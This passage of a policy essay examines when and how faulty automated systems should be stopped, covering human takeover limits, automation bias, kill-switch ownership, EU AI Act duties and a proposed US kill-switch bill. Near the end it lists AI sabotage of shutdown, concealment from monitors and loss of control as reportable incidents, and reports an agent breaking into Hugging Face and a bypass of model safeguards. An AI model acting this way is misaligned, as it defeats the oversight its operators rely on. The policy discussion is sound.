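This objection is weak for Robodebt and MiDAS's fraud findings. They took money from people, so a pause would at worst have delayed the recovery of some genuine debts. The objection is much stronger for a system that grants benefits. Michigan faced the opposite danger in 2020, when the pandemic brought a surge of claims and the agency had to choose between paying quickly and guarding against overpayment. WKAR's *Auditor General's report finds UIA overpaid nearly $4 billion in unemployment claims* (2021) gives the state auditor's estimate that the agency overpaid pandemic-related claims by $3.9 billion. Bridge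 Michigan reports that the agency removed fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic.

It is often best to disengage the system only partially, so that it still approves claims automatically but staff decide every claim it would refuse. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims a month, of which the system would approve 8,000 and refuse 2,000. If a claim takes an hour to decide and the agency has 14 officials who each work 150 hours a month, they can decide 2,100 claims a month, which is enough to cover the refusals but not all 10,000 claims.

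| | Claims officials must decide | Claims they can decide | Added to the backlog each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disengagement | 10,000 | 2,100 | 7,900 |
| Automated approvals, human refusals | 2,000 | 2,100 | 0 |

If the system were fully disengaged for three months, 23,700 people would be waiting, most of them entitled to payment. If approvals stayed automated, the officials would keep up and have 100 hours left, enough to check 1% of the approvals.

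They need to make those checks because this arrangement does nothing about wrongful approvals. Criminals may also learn which claims pass without human review. If the fault doubles refusals to 4,000, the officials fall behind by 1,900 a month, and the agency should consider provisional payments for people who have waited too long. It should also be slow to reclaim money from people who told the truth but were overpaid because of its own mistake, or it will repeat some of the harm Robodebt did.

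The equivalent rule for fraud detection is to let the system clear people automatically but require a person to make any finding of fraud. Michigan adopted the second part after August 2015, when it limited fraud findings to trained staff. Staff need enough time and skill to decide cases themselves rather than just confirm the system's suggestions.

A wrong loan approval can hurt the borrower as well as the bank, so a bank that keeps approvals automated during a fault should limit them to small loans for applicants well above its usual standard.

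Prioritising unfavourable results for human review can be dangerous in medicine, where a falsely reassuring result may do more harm. If software misses a cancer on a chest X-ray, the patient may go untreated. If it reports a tumour that isn't there, a radiologist will probably check the image. During a fault, a hospital should therefore send radiologists the X-rays the software reported as normal first, even though there are usually many more of them.

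Sepsis alerts are harder to divide, because staff already decide what to do about each alert and nobody reviews the patients who get no alert. The harm from switching them off depends on how much they help. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024), which combined earlier studies, found that patients' risk of death was 19% lower with alert systems. If the alerts caused that difference and 14% of patients would die without them, switching them off would lead to about 27 more deaths per 1,000 patients. But these studies covered many kinds of alert, and hospitals that install alerts may improve their care in other ways at the same time.

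A model like Michigan's, which found few cases that clinicians had missed, would save far fewer lives. Even a better model often interrupts staff. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports six false alerts for every true one at its chosen threshold. A hospital with 70 alerts a day at that rate would have 10 true ones, and it should find out how many of those 10 patients its staff would have treated in time anyway. If staff would have treated nearly all of them in time, the hospital can switch the alerts off during a surge with little harm, but if they would have treated only half, it would do better to raise the threshold or bring in more nurses.

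## Whether people can take over

The benefits agency could hand refusals back to people because it had 14 officials who knew how to decide a claim. Many organisations that automate a job don't keep such people, or have moved them to other work. Yet most rules on human override assume that somebody can step in. The assumption has five parts:

- a person is available when the system fails;
- that person notices the failure in time;
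- they have the skill and information to do the work;
- they have real authority to change the outcome;
- they do less harm with their own errors than the system would.

All five conditions must hold at once for a person to take over successfully. If each held in 90% of failures, independently of the others, a person would succeed in only 59% of them. The true figure would probably be a bit higher, because an overloaded reviewer tends to fail several conditions at once.

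Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over from a system that has failed, catching its errors while it runs, and working with it so well that person and system together do better than either alone. Each is harder than the one before. Studies of drivers mostly test taking over, while studies of doctors and officials mostly test catching errors, so poor results in one setting don't necessarily apply to the other.

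### How many people a full stop needs

Suppose a system makes 20,000 decisions a day, and one member of staff can make 60. If the system is stopped completely, 334 staff must work each day to replace it (20,000/60, rounded up). If 15% of staff are on leave or ill on a typical day, the organisation has to employ about 393.

If only 100 staff are working, they decide 6,000 cases each day and the backlog grows by 14,000 each day. The last column below assumes that the system then resumes taking all new cases and the 100 staff work only on the backlog.

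| Working days without the system | Cases waiting | Working days to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,000 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 70,000 | 11.7 |
| 20 | 280,000 | 46.7 |

The 100 staff can properly take over 30% of the 20,000 daily decisions, since each person can make 60 in an eight-hour day at eight minutes per decision. Managers will be tempted to ask them to work faster, but to cover all 20,000, each person would have to make 200 decisions a day at 2.4 minutes each, and would probably end up approving whatever looks normal. It is more honest to disengage the system only partially, and the organisation should know in advance which 30% of decisions it would give to staff.

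Two AI systems with almost the same accuracy can need different numbers of human reviewers, so accuracy alone does not show whether an organisation has enough staff. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a result from *READY or Not* in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. At 20,000 cases a day, the first would need 131 reviewers and the second 99. An organisation with 100 reviewers could run the second system but not the first.

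### How long drivers need

Driving provides the best measurements of takeover time, because a simulator can record exactly when the car signals the driver to take over and when the driver responds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, with the averages of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most drivers respond fairly quickly but some take far longer, so a time limit based on the average would be too short for the slower ones.

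These figures also leave out the time drivers need to regain control, because Liang and colleagues stop counting at the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. In the simulator experiment in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car. The slowest took 21.2 seconds to regain control after pressing the button. The average total of about seven seconds is within the ten that the UN's lane-keeping rules allow before the car begins to stop by itself, but the slowest drivers would exceed that limit.

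Some cars give drivers very little notice to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations beyond their systems' limits. The cars issued a takeover request only about half a second before leaving the lane. A driver who waited for the request would almost certainly respond too late.

Evidence on how well people drive after a takeover used to come mostly from simulators. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. The systems controlled speed and steering while the driver supervised. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. For these, Wang and Zhou measured *time to collision*, the time until the two vehicles would hit if neither changed speed.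 The shortest time to collision in the five seconds after the system switched off was lower than in the five seconds before in 78.5% of cases. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

Danger usually kept rising for a moment after the handover, even with drivers who were supposed to be watching the road. In about two thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system switched off. The rise does not show that the drivers did worse than the system would have. They often took over because the gap was already shrinking, and a car takes time to slow down whoever brakes. A threshold for handing over therefore has to leave room for the situation to get worse before it improves.

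Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve when drivers have somewhat more time than they need to take over, but worsen if the warning comes much too early, partly because drivers may mistake it for a false alarm.

Notice also does little for someone who has just woken up. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, studied 24 people who slept in a driving simulator and then had 30 seconds to take over. When participants woke from the deeper stages of sleep, their heart rates rose while their brain activity still partly resembled sleep. An earlier analysis of the same experiment had found that they also made more driving errors. The participants were already short of sleep, which probably made the effect stronger. Tomzig and colleagues note that aviation guidelines recommend that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after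 a nap before returning to duty. A bank that calls an analyst at three in the morning should likewise not assume that a competent person is in charge as soon as the analyst answers the phone.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, published its final report in 2012. The autopilot was conventional software rather than AI, but the accident is the clearest example of a handover from automation to people that failed even though the crew had minutes to respond.

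1. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a *stall*, in which the wings lose lift because the nose is too high for the airflow.
2. The co-pilot who took the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed.
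3. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The correct response was to lower the nose, but the co-pilot mostly kept pulling it up.
4. The measured airspeed then fell so low that the computer treated the data as invalid and silenced the warning. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the data became valid again and the warning came back, as if lowering the nose were the mistake.
5. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later.

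Correct airspeed readings had returned within about a minute. Two pilots were at the controls throughout, knew at once that the autopilot was off, and had full authority. But they lacked usable information and skill in this particular task. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings, and ordinary flights gave them almost no practice because automation normally did that work.

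One accident can't establish how often this happens, and other crews who lost their airspeed readings in the same way kept control. But it shows that having a qualified person in place is not always a sufficient fallback. It also shows that handovers are most dangerous when a system shuts off because its inputs are bad, since the person taking over has to rely on the same inputs. A bank analyst would have this problem when taking over from a credit model after a data supplier changed a format, because the analyst would be reading the same wrong figures.

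Sometimes the crew doesn't notice the fault. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182. The automatic throttle malfunctioned, and the pilots went several minutes without checking what the engines were doing. When the autopilot disconnected, they could not recover.

### Doctors after they have grown used to AI

Skill can also fade in people who still do the work every day. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The centres then used it only on some days, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it.

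One study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before hospitals introduced it with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 points). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall. Taken at face value, the result means that if a hospital switched the AI off, its doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 than before it introduced the software.

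The study has real weaknesses. It did not randomise doctors' exposure to AI, and the patients differed somewhat between the two periods. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which strongly affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal changes could explain some of the result. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per examination did not change.

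A Norwegian trial tested the question more directly and found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

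| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors' rise from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each examination, so the trial found no clear gain or loss of skill among them. This is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the statistical interval still includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also left out the smallest polyps, which may be the ones that doctors stop looking for when software marks them. AI did not help the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, so they may never have come to depend on it.

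The studies make loss of skill plausible but don't establish how large it is. A hospital can't assume that either result applies to its own doctors, so it has to measure how well they perform without the AI. It can do this with little effort by switching the software off on random days, as the Polish centres did.

### Reviewers who follow the machine

A reviewer who works beside the system may keep the skill to do the job and still miss the system's mistakes. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias caused 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, and these were errors that human review was supposed to prevent. The figure is a share of the errors, not of all diagnoses, so it doesn't show that the clinicians did worse with AI than without it.

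Algorithmic advice can also distort decisions about some groups more than others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen asked people to assess defendants before trial, with or without a risk score. In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions. Green and Chen also reported that participants predicted less accurately than the score alone, even when they could see it. The participants were members of the public recruited online. Judges might do better, though they also have less time per case.

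Some kinds of review are impossible however hard the reviewer tries. Htin gives the example of a hospital that buys AI because it detects patterns in scans that the human eye can't see. A doctor can't check such a finding by looking at the scan again. The hospital would need another test, such as a biopsy, or a record of how often similar findings proved right.

Htin suggests that reviewers commit to a view before they see the system's output, for example by having judges write down their reasoning before the risk score appears. This should reduce automation bias, but it takes nearly as long as making the decision without AI. Training reviewers on the system's known failures takes less time. An analyst who has seen what the credit model does when a supplier changes a format is more likely to recognise the problem next time.

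### Responsibility without power

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. An analyst may have an override button but need a manager's signature to use it, or may be questioned about every override but never about approvals.

The incentives matter even when the formal power is real. Suppose an analyst suffers ten times as much blame for wrongly overriding the model as for wrongly agreeing with it. If *p* is the chance that the model is wrong, overriding is better for the analyst only when

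$$p\times1>(1-p)\times10,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{10}{11}\approx91\%.$$

The analyst will then approve outputs that are 80% likely to be wrong. Doubling both penalties would not change this, because only their ratio matters. An organisation that wants real overrides has to penalise each of the two mistakes according to the harm it does.

Htin uses the term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software misclassified the victim. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been watching a television programme, with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the family. The driver was clearly at fault, but inattention during hours of passive monitoring is predictable, and a company that relies on unbroken attention has chosen a weak safeguard.

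### Green's critique and what came after

The standard critique of these rules is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and argued that people can't reliably perform the oversight they require. He also argued that the promise of a human check lets agencies adopt flawed systems and lets both agencies and vendors avoid blame. Green proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

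Later research supports the first point but makes it more specific. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination performed worse than the better of the two alone. It outperformed both where people alone were more accurate than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was more accurate. So adding a reviewer to a system that outperforms the staff often makes its decisions worse, as when the bank's analysts spoiled good credit decisions.

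Stop rules can still be useful because people may be more accurate than a badly faulty model. But reviewers have to know that the model has become faulty, and the evidence on automation bias suggests that they often won't work this out from single cases. A monitor that tracks error rates should therefore tell them when to stop trusting the system.

Green's second point is harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems agencies would have rejected without the promise of oversight. But it fits Robodebt, where a manual step added in 2017 left the unlawful averaging in place. Green's remedy would have exposed that flaw if the agency had disclosed its own test results.

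### The dispute over a human in the loop

Financial regulators have begun to question whether people can approve everything AI agents do. In the June speech, Breeden called reliance on a human in the loop for all agents' actions "unlikely to be realistic" and suggested that more sophisticated forms of governance may be necessary. A month earlier, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board considered overall accountability more important than keeping a human in the loop.

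Legislators still want people to oversee AI systems. The EU delayed its human-oversight requirements but kept them. Htin cites a California bill, SB 833, that would require real-time monitoring and human approval before AI carries out actions in critical infrastructure.

The regulators are right that there are too many transactions for people to approve each one. The bank could not staff even a one-minute check of every payment, and an agent that trades or pays in milliseconds is useless if it waits for a signature. Reviewers facing that volume would also be rushed and approve whatever looks normal. But an executive with overall accountability for 2 million payments a day won't notice the pensioner at the pharmacy, and will learn of a fault only if the firm measures the right thing.

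Legislators have the strongest case for requiring human approval when an action is rare and hard to reverse. An engineer can easily review ten requests a year from an AI to shut down part of a water plant, but not thousands of pump adjustments a day. If a law requires approval for "actions" without distinguishing between the two, either the plant will stall while it waits for approvals or the engineer will approve requests without reviewing them.

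Breeden objected to involving a person in every action. That objection is compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires only that people be able to step in, but it conflicts with rules like the California bill and with claims that human approval makes an action safe.

Current practice still relies heavily on people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. Firms can therefore still choose where to require human approval. That choice gets harder as agents take on longer tasks and the people who used to do them move elsewhere.

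### Paying for a fallback that nobody can see

A bank that buys an AI service with "human backup" can't easily tell whether the provider employs capable people or only lists someone on a form. Bauer models whether a contract could solve this. The provider could promise a large payment if the backup fails. That promise costs little if the provider's staff rescue most failures but a great deal if the staff don't exist, so it can help the bank tell the two kinds of provider apart.

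The promise has to be larger than the loss, because the customer can't always prove that the provider failed. Suppose a failure costs the bank $100,000. In one of Bauer's settings, the chance of proving it is 85%. This falls further if the checking software uses the same underlying AI model as the system it checks, because both then make the same mistakes. If the overlap is 40%, the chance is 0.85 × (1 − 0.4) = 51%. The promised payment, *L*, must then satisfy

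$$0.51\times L\ge\$100{,}000,\qquad\text{so}\qquad L\ge\$196{,}000.$$

If courts enforce only the actual loss of $100,000, the bank can expect just $51,000, and the promise is no longer evidence that the backup is real. In the model, customers then won't pay extra for real backup, and providers stop maintaining it. Bauer applies this to the United States, where contract law generally limits agreed damages to a reasonable estimate of the loss.

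English law is more flexible. Since 2015, courts have enforced an agreed payment for breach of contract, even if it exceeds the loss, as long as it is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that a court would recognise an interest in real human backup only where promises to provide it work, and they work only if people expect courts to enforce them. The expectation of enforcement can therefore be self-fulfilling. On Bauer's figures for England, the multiple of the loss that people expect courts to enforce rises towards 4 if it starts above 1.77 and falls to 1 if it starts below.

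A loss of insurance can push the market below that point, because the promise is credible only if the provider can pay. Some insurers began excluding generative AI in January 2026. In the model, if providers can cover only 1.5 times the value of the work for long enough, the expected multiple falls to 1 and stays there after insurance returns.

In Bauer's model, larger enforceable penalties on providers can strengthen oversight. The model doesn't cover penalties on individual reviewers, which may make them cautious about overriding. It is also untested. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised an interest in human backup, and based the figures on legal sources and assumptions, not data. Bauer checked the core logic with a proof checker, which rules out some mathematical errors but can't show that courts behave as assumed. Companies could also avoid the problem by drafting the contract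 differently, for example by setting a lower price when the provider can't demonstrate its backup. For a bank, a surprise test of the provider's staff is probably more informative than any penalty clause.

### A threshold that depends on the fallback

These limits change the threshold for stopping a system. In the earlier example of 20,000 decisions a day, suppose that each wrong decision costs $100 and each case still waiting at the end of a day costs $10. Practised staff get 5% of cases wrong. Once repaired, the system quickly decides any waiting cases and gets 1% of them wrong. With 334 practised staff and no switching cost, a full stop is worthwhile as soon as the system's error rate, *e*, exceeds 5%.

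With 100 staff and a fault that lasts one day, a stop is worthwhile only if

$$20{,}000\times e\times\$100>\underbrace{6{,}000\times0.05\times\$100}_{\text{staff errors}}+\underbrace{14{,}000\times\$10}_{\text{waiting}}+\underbrace{14{,}000\times0.01\times\$100}_{\text{later errors}},$$

which gives *e* > 9.2%. The table repeats the calculation for a five-day fault, during which the backlog grows every day, and for staff who are out of practice and get 10% wrong.

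| Fallback | Threshold, one-day fault | Threshold, five-day fault |
|---|---|---|
| 334 practised staff | 5% | 5% |
| 334 staff out of practice | 10% | 10% |
| 100 practised staff | 9.2% | 23.2% |
| 100 staff out of practice | 10.7% | 24.7% |

An organisation that sets its threshold at 5% because its staff used to make 5% errors could do great harm by following that rule. With 100 practised staff, it should stop the system only for the 6,000 cases they can handle, where the threshold is still 5%. For a stop rule to work, the organisation needs a staffed and practised fallback, with current figures for how many cases it can take, how soon it can start, and how often it makes errors.

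It can collect most of these in normal operation. If it sends a random 1% of cases to staff without showing them the system's output, they will have 200 cases a day, which is less than four people's work. Rotating the job among the 100 staff gives each a full day of practice about every 30 working days. If auditors recheck 1,000 of the resulting decisions and find 5% wrong, the estimate is accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points. Nobody knows whether one day in 30 is enough to preserve the skill, but a rising error rate would be a sign that it isn't.

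Random cases won't show how long a takeover takes, so the organisation also has to practise one without warning, including at night and with some of its data missing. If the exercise fails, the organisation can hire and train people, automate fewer decisions, or build a fallback that doesn't depend on people, such as the insulin pump's preset dose. Until one of these works, it should treat its written threshold as unproven.

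## Who can order a stop and who can allow a restart

Even with a sound threshold and a practised fallback, a bank can leave a faulty model running because nobody with the power to stop it does so. Six kinds of people and institutions can hold that power. The speeds in the table are rough judgements.

| Holder | What it can see | What it stands to lose | How fast it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontline operator | Single cases, as they happen | Their standing at work, if a stop proves needless | Seconds, if allowed |
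| Named executive | The firm's totals and its fallback | Revenue from a stop, or their job if a fault goes on | Minutes to hours |
| Provider | The model's workings and its faults at other customers | Fees and reputation | Minutes, for a model it hosts |
| Sector regulator | Reports from many firms, often late | Public trust, after either a disaster or a needless stop | Days to weeks |
| Court | The evidence that the parties bring | Very little | Days in urgent cases, otherwise months or years |
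| National government | Intelligence about threats, but little about who depends on a model | Political support | Hours, once it decides |

It makes sense to let the people closest to the work order small, brief stops, and to leave wide or long ones to people who can see the consequences. An analyst can see that a pensioner's card has failed at a pharmacy, but not whether this is one of 2,000 wrong blocks that day or 12,000. A government may know that criminals have found a way to misuse a model without knowing which hospitals would lose a service if the model were stopped. The bank could let any analyst move one country's payments to the fixed rules for an hour, after which an executive has to extend the stop or end it.

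### A named owner

Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, argue that a kill switch needs an owner who can take the model offline, clear conditions for doing so, and someone who will explain the failure to the regulator. They warn that a committee sharing this responsibility tends to stall when speed matters. A kill switch also provides no real control if managers would never use it because essential work would stop too.

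A single owner will sometimes be asleep or on holiday, so the bank needs at least two. Suppose each of two executives answers the phone within an hour 80% of the time, independently of the other. The bank can then get a stop within an hour in 96% of cases if either executive can order it, but in only 64% if both must agree. Either one should therefore be able to order a stop alone, while a restart can usually wait until both agree.

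The executive also has a reason to delay a stop, because it shows up at once in the bank's figures as missed fraud and overtime, while customers bear part of the harm from wrong blocks. The bank can reduce this pressure by judging the decision on what the executive knew at the time, even if the alarm later proves false.

### What the bank survey asked

*72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) covers a survey that is easy to misread. The compliance company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US banking professionals in April 2026, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" (*AI Risk and Governance Index*, Wolters Kluwer, 2026). Of the respondents, 37.83% chose regulatory reporting for AI failures, 34.35% chose kill-switch protocols, and the rest chose customer remediation or preparedness for adversarial attacks. The 72% in the headline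 is the sum of the first two figures.

The survey establishes that 79 of the 230 respondents considered stopping a model their institution's weakest point. It doesn't show that 34% of banks lack kill switches, let alone 72%. A respondent whose bank has a good kill switch might still name it as the weakest of four strong areas, and one whose bank has none might name reporting because that is even worse. The survey also counted people rather than banks. The company's press release, Wolters Kluwer (2026), describes the 34% as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place", which the question didn't ask.

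ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, asked more than 3,400 professionals how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (ISACA, 2026) reports that 56% did not know and 32% believed they could do it within an hour. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI. These answers are beliefs, not results from timed exercises, and the poll covers many industries, but they suggest that a lack of preparation is common.

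### When the provider holds the switch

Duffus and May point out that banks generally buy their AI, so the power to detect a fault and take the system offline often lies with the vendor. A bank can usually stop sending payments to a separate fraud model, but this is harder when the model is part of a vendor's larger payment product. Naming an executive to order a stop achieves little in that case unless the contract lets the executive turn off the model without the rest of the product. Duffus and May also recommend contract terms that require the vendor to report incidents promptly, announce changes to the model and pass on complaints that suggest a problem.

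A provider can quickly stop a model it hosts. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI's responders must pause an agent's activity after an alert unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Pausing when responders are still unsure is a good default for the provider's own experiments, but it is riskier when thousands of customers depend on the system, because the provider can't see what each of them would use instead.

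### The EU's sequence of duties

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the deployer, the provider and a public authority. For a bank, that authority is normally its financial supervisor.

| Who acts | Test | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer (Article 26) | Reason to consider that use according to the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | Suspend use; inform the provider or distributor and the authority | "Without undue delay" for informing; none stated for suspending |
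| Provider (Article 20) | Reason to consider that the system breaks the Act's requirements | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it | Immediately |
| Provider (Article 73) | A serious incident with at least a reasonably likely link to the system | Report to the authority | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Authority (Article 73) | Receipt of that report | Take appropriate measures | 7 days |
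| Authority (Article 79) | Sufficient reason to consider that a system presents a risk, then a finding that it breaks the Act | Require correction, withdrawal or recall | At most 15 working days for the operator to comply |
| Authority (Article 79) | The operator fails to act | Restrict or ban the system, or withdraw or recall it | None stated |

The deployer's test for stopping a system is the easiest to meet, because a bank doesn't have to show that the model breaks any rule. The European Commission's text of Article 26 lets a bank satisfy its duty to monitor the system by following financial rules on internal governance, but that concession doesn't mention the duty to suspend.

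The European Commission's *Article 20* has a narrower trigger for correction, because the provider must have reason to think that its system breaks the Act. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also inform the authority and investigate the cause with the deployer that reported it. Article 82, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 82 Compliant AI Systems Which Present a Risk*, lets the authority require measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but could still hurt people.

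A serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The deployer tells the provider first. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidance requires the deployer to report the incident itself if the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours. A first report may be incomplete. Until the provider has informed the authority, it must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause (see also the law firm Latham & Watkins). This doesn't prevent a stop, but engineers should save a copy of the faulty model before they repair it.

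These deadlines are too long to protect people if the bank does nothing. Suppose the credit model wrongly refuses 20% of 10,000 monthly applicants instead of 4%, and the extra refusals, about 53 a day, fall mainly on one nationality, in breach of EU discrimination law. If the provider reports on the fifteenth day and the authority stops the system seven days later, as the European Commission's *Article 73* allows, there will be about 1,170 extra refusals. If the authority instead gives the provider the full 15 working days to correct the system, the total rises to about 1,920, plus any during the authority's evaluation, for which the Act sets no time limit. The bank could prevent nearly all of these refusals by suspending the model on the day it noticed the problem.

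Under *Article 79* of the EU AI Act, a national ban is deemed justified if neither the Commission nor another EU country's authority objects within three months. The article applies to any AI system that presents a risk, so a supervisor could evaluate the bank's fraud model if it left people without medicine. But the supervisor can order a correction only after finding that the system breaks the Act, and few of the Act's requirements apply to fraud models. Article 82 wouldn't apply, because it covers only high-risk systems. The supervisor would probably have to rely on banking law.

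The authority's powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, but the duties of providers and deployers don't begin until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the authority has little to enforce against high-risk systems. If the bank's tool runs on a general-purpose model, the Commission may also ask the model's provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, under a power set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*.

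### What a court can add

Courts usually act late: Robodebt's income averaging continued for nine months after Madeleine Masterton sued. But a judge has no revenue or policy to protect, and can bind a ministry as well as a company. A court can also order a temporary stop within days if waiting would cause harm that money can't repair. A borrower who has only a refusal letter will rarely have enough evidence for such an order, so this power works best when a regulator or an advocacy group can obtain the system's error rates.

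### The AI Kill Switch bill

In the United States, a bill called H.R. 9917 would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI company to slow down or shut down a system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company is covered only if it meets all three of these conditions:

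- it operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices, or a product that includes one;
- it offers that technology to others, for example as a hosted service;
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The department could change these definitions by rule. As written, they would cover a few large AI companies but hardly any banks, hospitals or utilities, though an order against a supplier would affect all its customers.

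A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from producing outputs, cut off all users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. It would have to account for the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

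Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. Any one of four events would count, provided it happened outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism;
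- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The threshold for deaths and damage is unusually exact, but it is met only after a disaster. A malfunction that killed nine people and caused $99 million in damage would fall short of it. The other three events require no harm, and the definition of lost control is so broad that, read literally, it could include an agent that ignores an operator's instruction in any "high-stakes context". The department's discretion may therefore matter more than the numerical threshold.

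Under the bill, the department could issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred", and the order would have to be proportionate. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, one supporter describes a power to act when a system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe. But in the bill, credible risk matters only for the graduated measures that companies might have to build.

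The release also presents the bill as an answer to two recent incidents, but the bill would probably not have applied to either. In July, an agent built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this breach began during a test of an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems offered to others and excludes incidents in testing. The other incident was the June order against Anthropic, which came after someone demonstrated a way around two models' safeguards. Getting around a safeguard isn't one of the four events.

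A company that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating an emergency order. One day of the higher penalty is more than two weeks of the smallest covered company's revenue from the technology, but only about three and a half hours of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year from it. The government might therefore need a court order to make the larger company comply, and the bill lets the Attorney General seek one.

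Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If it doesn't, the bill lapses in January and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Lieu will be part of the House's Democratic leadership by then.

### Anthropic's June withdrawal

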